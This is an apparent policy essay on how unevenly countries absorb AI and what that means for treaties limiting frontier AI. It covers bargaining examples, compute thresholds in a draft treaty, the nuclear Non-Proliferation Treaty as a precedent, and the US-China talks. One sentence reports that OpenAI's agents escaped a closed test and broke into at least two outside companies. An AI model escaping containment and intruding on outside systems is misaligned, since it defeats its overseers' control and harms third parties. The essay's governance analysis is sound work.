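A middle power has an advanced or large economy but no frontier developer of its own. Its cheapest option is to buy access to foreign models, which gives its firms the best tools immediately and leaves public money for training and reorganisation. The June order showed the risk of relying on foreign models. Foreign banks have since begun to spread their business over more suppliers, according to *Anthropic curbs and cost fears spur banks to shop around for AI*. This protects them from one company's decisions, but it does little against an order from Washington if every supplier is American.

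A country that builds its own AI model and data centres at least partly removes the risk of losing access to AI because of a foreign decision. Clancy and Naugle compare AI with air power, where a country that can't design or build its own aircraft always relies on a foreign supplier. A French or Japanese model that runs on Nvidia chips still depends on an American company. Cost is the larger objection, since American technology companies are spending more on compute in 2026 than Germany spends in its regular federal budget.

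The best argument for building a national model is Cohen and Levinthal's point that doing your own research makes it easier to use other people's. A national laboratory could be worth its cost because of the engineers it trains, even if its models are never the best. It stops being worthwhile if the government then pushes firms to use the weaker national model, which Leicht describes as a path into decline.

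Pooling compute spreads the cost. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* argues that foreign governments would hesitate to restrict a continent that owns a meaningful share of the world's compute. The argument is reasonable, but Europe's share is small, and members of a pool have to agree on where to build and who gets priority. Negotiating as a bloc didn't obviously help in June. The European Commission raised the ban with the Trump administration and Britain asked for an exemption alone, but both regained access to Fable 5 on the same day.

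Specialising in bottleneck goods suits complex economies, whose firms already make things close to what the AI industry needs. It brings income and some protection against being cut off from advanced AI. But a bottleneck can disappear when a rival catches up or a new design avoids it, and selling lasers to chipmakers does not help the country's own hospitals use AI. Chile and Nigeria could not start making precision machinery for the industry soon, though Chile has minerals to sell.

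A middle power can combine these options, and a modest amount of its own compute would protect it against the worst risk of buying. Suppose 5 million people in hospitals, utilities and government each need an AI model to produce 100,000 tokens (word fragments) in an eight-hour day, and a chip produces 1,000 a second while running an open-weight model. The country would need about 17,000 chips, roughly half of what Washington authorised for G42. If those people also ran agents all day, the country could need ten times as many chips.

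## What uneven absorption means for international agreements

When Washington cut off foreign users of Anthropic's models in June 2026, its allies could only ask for an exemption, because no agreement gave them a right to access. A treaty on advanced AI could create one, but its terms would have to satisfy governments that benefit from AI to very different degrees. A country that absorbs AI well has much more to lose from a slowdown than one that barely uses it.

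### A bargaining example

An example with invented numbers shows how much two governments' interests can differ. Let r be a country's absorption rate, the share of AI's potential gain that it gets, from 0 to 1. If all countries race to develop AI, each gains 10r and has an expected loss of 4 from accidents, attacks and loss of control over AI. If all slow down, each gains 5r and has an expected loss of 1.

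| Absorption rate | All race | All slow down | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4 | 3 | Racing, by 1 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 2 | None |
| 0.2 | −2 | 0 | Slowing down, by 2 |

In a world of two countries, with absorption rates of 0.8 and 0.2, racing is worth 2 in total and slowing down is worth 3. Both would be better off if the low absorber gave the high absorber something worth between 1 and 2 in return for accepting limits. That would usually mean a poorer country compensating a richer one, probably with minerals, market access or political support instead of money. With three high absorbers and one low absorber, racing is worth 10 in total and slowing down is worth 9, so no compensation could make all four prefer limits.

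Beliefs about risk can affect whether a country prefers limits more than absorption does. If governments put the risk cost of racing at 6, every country with a rate below 1 would prefer limits. If they put it at 2, only countries with a rate below 0.2 would. American and Chinese officials who disagree about the danger could disagree about a treaty even if their economies absorbed AI equally well.

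The example leaves out cheating. Suppose a country that races while the others slow down loses 2.5 to risk. At a rate of 0.5, it gets 1 if everyone races, 1.5 if everyone slows down and 2.5 if it races alone. It would gain from a treaty but gain more by breaking it while the others comply, so the treaty would need inspections. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the same reasoning to companies.

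Governments also care about their rank. In the example, racing puts the high absorber's gains 6 ahead of the low absorber's, and slowing down cuts that lead to 3. A great power might count the smaller lead as a loss in itself. The example also leaves out income from selling AI. The United States ranks only 21st in AI use, but its companies sell most of the strongest models, so it would lose more from a slowdown than its own use suggests. Most countries have no frontier developer that could race, so their preferences matter only if they have something to bargain with.

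Finally, absorption rates change, so a government that expects its rate to rise from 0.2 to 0.7 within a decade would be reluctant to accept a permanent limit.

### Which states have to join

The number of states an agreement needs depends on what it limits. A limit on training the largest models needs the United States and China above all, because they have acquired about 82 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that an American pause alone would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A joint pause would last perhaps a couple of years before a developer elsewhere did.

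Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US group that expects human extinction if companies use current methods to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every mental task. Their draft treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴.

Many countries could already exceed that limit. An H100 chip running at half its peak speed does about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so a run of 10²⁴ operations takes a billion chip-seconds. Japan's main public AI machine, which has 6,128 chips of similar speed, could finish one in about two days. Sixteen H100s would need about two years, which helps explain why the draft forbids anyone to keep more than sixteen outside monitored facilities. A treaty between the United States and China would therefore also have to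 cover Japan, Germany, the United Arab Emirates and every other country with a large data centre.

Countries such as the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and Germany make bottleneck goods. If they joined the treaty, a government outside it would struggle to get new chips. But their firms earn more when other countries race to develop AI. People in Japan use little AI, for example, but a slowdown would still cost the country sales of chipmaking tools and chemicals. So these countries might need compensation even if their own absorption rates are low.

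### Complexity as a sign of breakout

Breakout time is how long a state would need to do what a limit forbids after deciding to break it. Governments have long used it to judge how close a country is to a nuclear weapon. Economic complexity could be a rough sign of a country's breakout time for AI, because a country that already makes precision machinery and fine chemicals is closer to making chips.

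A state that already has chips can break out of an agreement quickly, however simple its exports are. The Emirates rank well below the most complex economies, but the Emirati company G42 has a licence for up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips. If governments decommissioned existing chips and the factories that make them, Scher and colleagues think a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. Know-how would then matter far more, and economic complexity should be a better guide to which countries could rebuild first.

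Nuclear history gives reason for caution even then. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, although most of its exports were goods that countries with simple economies could make. North Korea followed in 2006. Japan and Germany could probably have built a bomb decades ago but chose not to. A determined government can put its few specialists into one project, as Russia did with submarines before 1914, and an average over all exports won't reflect that project.

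The ECI also doesn't measure intentions, and Australia jumped about thirty places after a change in method, so it would be unsafe to use a rank to trigger inspections. Inspectors would do better to count chips, power connections and researchers. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute to the research they want to restrict. Complexity would be more useful for estimating how long a country under sanctions would take to replace the parts it can no longer import.

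### Limits on training, chips or use

A limit on training leaves people free to use existing models, so countries would compete less on inventing AI and more on absorbing it. The equation for imported AI suggests that this would narrow the gap between countries. In the earlier example, cutting the frontier's growth rate from 0.5 to 0.1 a year raises the weak absorber from 50 to 83 percent of the frontier and the strong one from 80 to 95 percent.

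The weak absorber would still have worse AI than if the race had continued. After ten years of fast growth, AI half as effective as the frontier would be about 74 times as effective as today's best AI, while AI at 83 percent of the slower frontier would be only 2.3 times as effective. The country would have to care a good deal about risk, or about its relative position, to prefer slower growth.

Limits on training also weaken over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a run of 10²² operations, which needs no approval, would match the capability of today's banned runs after a little over four years. Their draft therefore also restricts research on better training methods, though it exempts narrow applications such as self-driving cars.

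The restriction on research would make it harder for countries to absorb AI, an effect the draft does not discuss. If Cohen and Levinthal are right, a ban that closed university AI groups in Brazil or Poland would leave those countries with fewer people able to adapt the models that remain legal. A narrow ban would do less damage, but it would be harder to police.

Chips are easier to find than algorithms because thousands of them need a building and a power supply. But people need chips to run models as well as to train them. The middle power that wanted about 17,000 chips to protect its hospitals and utilities from a foreign cut-off would have to put them in monitored facilities, with inspectors on site at first. Under the draft, the United States and China would be the first members of the council in charge. A government that bought chips to depend less on Washington might not welcome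 that.

Limits on use are the hardest to verify, because the same drone can fly with or without a person choosing its target, depending on its software. They also need the most countries to join. Ukraine, a fairly poor country, made millions of drones largely from commercial parts, so a ban that only the great powers accepted would not cover many armies.

The November 2026 talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva show how difficult it is to reach international agreement. They took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 states have ratified. The convention works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding treaty, and that campaigners counted 98 states that supported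 one or were open to it. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law was enough.

The members agreed only that a group of experts would draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and they will decide afterwards whether to make it binding. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief called the agreement a "significant achievement", while activists called the mandate watered down.

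The split roughly fits the bargaining example, since the states best placed to use AI in war resisted limits and states with less to gain wanted them. But small countries without large armies tend to favour binding arms treaties whatever the technology, so their support for limits is weak evidence that absorption explains the split.

### The nuclear precedent

A country that gives something up will want something in return, and the best-known model for such a trade is the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970. Five states that had already tested nuclear weapons kept them and promised to negotiate disarmament. The other members promised not to acquire any and accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In exchange, Article IV recognised every member's right to peaceful nuclear technology, and members agreed to share equipment, materials and information.

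The treaty's record on nuclear weapons is fairly good. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, and nine have them today. American security guarantees to countries like Germany and Japan probably deserve part of the credit. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

The treaty's promise of peaceful nuclear technology has done much less. Only about thirty countries run nuclear power plants, and South Africa has the only one in Africa. The treaty gave other countries a right that most of them couldn't use. By a common rule of thumb, no single power station should supply more than a tenth of a grid's capacity, so a one-gigawatt reactor needs a grid of about ten gigawatts. Most African countries lack a grid that size, as well as the regulators and trained operators.

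The IAEA does help poorer members with simpler uses of nuclear technology, such as radiotherapy, crop breeding and pest control. For example, it helped rid Zanzibar of the tsetse fly by releasing sterilised males. But its fund for this work has been a little under €100 million a year for around 150 countries, or less than €700,000 each on average.

The Emirates are an exception that is relevant to AI. In 2009 they promised the United States not to enrich uranium or reprocess fuel. A South Korean company then built them four reactors, which supply about a quarter of their electricity. The Emirates could afford the whole package, including foreign experts, training and a new regulator, but most members could not.

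Civilian nuclear help can also lead to weapons. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann found in 2009 that countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they faced military threats. Governments that already wanted a bomb may have sought more civilian help, so the link may overstate the effect of that help. Supplier countries responded to the Indian test by tightening their export rules, and poorer NPT members have complained ever since that those rules undercut Article IV.

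### What would be a fair return

Offering access to models would repeat the weakness of Article IV, because the countries that absorb AI best would gain most. If a treaty gave members free access worth 2r, the country at 0.8 would get 1.6, more than enough to cover the 1 it loses by slowing down. The country at 0.2 would get only 0.4. It would gain 1 if the treaty instead paid for electricity, internet connections and training that raised its rate from 0.2 to 0.4.

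The trial in Kenyan clinics supports the same conclusion. The AI tool was already cheap, but officers often failed to act fully on its warnings, so better training or supervision might have helped more than cheaper access.

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (2025), from the Centre for the Governance of AI, distinguishes between sharing resources such as compute, sharing access to models, and sharing the income from them. Unlike the other two, income can be spent on whatever a country is missing, such as power lines or teachers, though its government can also waste it. Access to models costs the supplier almost nothing to provide, which is probably why rich countries will offer it first.

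The sums proposed so far are small. In February 2026 UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a $3 billion fund to build skills, data and affordable compute in developing countries. The largest American technology companies will spend about $3 billion on compute every two days this year.

A generous package also has the same problem as nuclear aid. In the example, raising a country's rate from 0.2 to 0.7 would make it prefer racing to limits. A treaty that helped weak absorbers a great deal could therefore lose their support, unless racing also came to look riskier. But some kinds of help are much safer than others. Teaching nurses to check a model's advice does not help anyone train a frontier model, while providing a large data centre or a research laboratory might.

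Members would also have to trust the supplier. Since 2019 the IAEA has kept a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan for members whose supplier cuts them off for political reasons. For AI, a third party could hold a copy of a model's weights and release it if the supplier's government stopped sales. Storing a file is much cheaper than storing uranium, but members would still need compute to run the model, and the extra copy would be another target for theft. Open-weight models already offer a similar guarantee for AI a few months behind the frontier.

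Benefits delivered gradually would hold a treaty together better than benefits delivered all at once, because members who cheated would lose the rest. That risk of loss would also make members uncomfortable, since a subscription that a council can cancel creates the kind of dependence that alarmed European governments in June.

### Proposals and talks since 2025

Proposals to stop or slow advanced AI have so far dealt much more with risk than with who gains. In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. Tens of thousands of people signed it. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, which came soon afterwards, mentions access to AI infrastructure as an inducement to join, with sanctions as the alternative. They accept that the political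 will for such a treaty does not yet exist and suggest building up to it in stages, beginning with confidence-building measures and transparency.

In July 2026 the forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen recommended a deal between all major powers to spread the arrival of superintelligence over perhaps a decade (Axios, *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence*, 2026). Later that month, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a closed test and broken into at least two outside companies. A week after that, AI workers published the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary, but did not ask for a slowdown itself (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

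The United States and China agreed during Xi Jinping's state visit in September to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that before the November meeting in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would share testing methods and set up a direct alert channel for serious incidents.

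Afterwards Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In 2024 President Biden and Xi made a narrower statement about the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither statement includes a way to verify compliance. In Shenzhen, Trump also opposed global rules on AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). The columnist Gideon Rachman, in The Straits Times' *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026), judged that the summit had produced no significant agreement.

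The United Nations has the widest membership but the least power over developers. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Irish Examiner's *Rapid spread of AI may worsen global inequality, UN warns* (2026) reports that the panel proposed a shared framework for responsible development as adoption spreads unevenly. The panel can't make rules, but it could give governments a measure of absorption that both donor and recipient accept, which they now lack. Without such a measure, nobody could tell whether the help promised in a treaty had worked.

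Middle powers are discussing coalitions of their own. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match the United States or China on its own, but that together they can keep a real choice between the two. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) argues that Britain should help organise this cooperation. Tapscott (2026), in *Middle Powers in the New Technology Order*, backs a proposal by Canadian foreign-policy experts for Canada and the EU to draft a Middle Power Charter, and wants it to cover technology.

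Such a coalition would have more bargaining power than its share of compute suggests. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026) concludes that controlling a bottleneck in the supply chain is valuable in almost every future it considers, and most valuable if AI progresses fast and the best models pull far ahead of cheap ones. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany could offer to enforce chip limits in return for guaranteed access to models. They would have to act together, but all four rely on American military protection and American chips, and Japan and South Korea compete with each other. Countries with neither bottleneck goods nor compute would have little to offer.

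Some of those countries may do better in regional trade agreements. An article by Australia's Lowy Institute, which Huxiu published in Chinese, argues that groups like the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) move faster than global bodies because they have fewer members with more similar interests. ASEAN is writing AI provisions into a digital trade agreement, and a country that broke them would risk losing trade benefits. The agreement could help members adopt AI under common rules, but it could not limit what American or Chinese laboratories train.

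### Whether agreements are unworkable or unfair

Sceptics can point to the Geneva talks, which produced another two years of drafting after more than a decade of discussion. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) warns that fast progress on global rules may be possible only after a crisis. Verification is also likely to get harder. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that better algorithms, or models that perform better when given more computing power during use, could undermine limits on training. And no coalition could safely use force against a nuclear-armed state that broke the rules.

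The consensus rule explains part of the Geneva result, but a treaty does not have to use it. In the 1990s, governments frustrated with the same convention negotiated a ban on anti-personnel landmines outside it. More than 160 states joined, but the United States, Russia and China did not, and Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided in 2025 to leave because they feared Russia. This route suits rules on weapons that many countries make. It would do little about frontier training, where an agreement would need the United States and China but perhaps not many others at the start.

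A crisis can also produce small agreements quickly. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline eight months after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, but the NPT opened for signature only in 1968. Like the hotline, the US–China incident channel is cheap and needs no inspections. Neither country gives up any gains from AI by using it, so differences in absorption hardly affect it. Limits on training would be much harder to agree on.

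The other main objection is that limits would freeze the current order. Indian officials have long called the NPT "nuclear apartheid" because it let five states keep weapons that it denied to everyone else. One difference is that Scher and colleagues' draft would ban new large training runs in America and China too. But the two countries would keep their existing models and run the council. A country that now gets little from AI would promise not to build what others already have.

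A slower frontier would help such a country catch up in use, as the equation suggests, if it could get the existing models and had the capacity to use them. So the objection is strongest against a treaty that only limits training. The timing of the benefits also matters. The NPT first ran for 25 years. When its members extended it indefinitely in 1995, the states without nuclear weapons gave up their best chance to make renewal depend on whether the others had kept their promises. An AI treaty could run for five years at a time, with renewal depending on measured progress in electricity, connections and skills. Shorter terms would also give a country that expected to absorb AI better an early chance to leave, and other members would have to allow for that when deciding how many chips it could keep.
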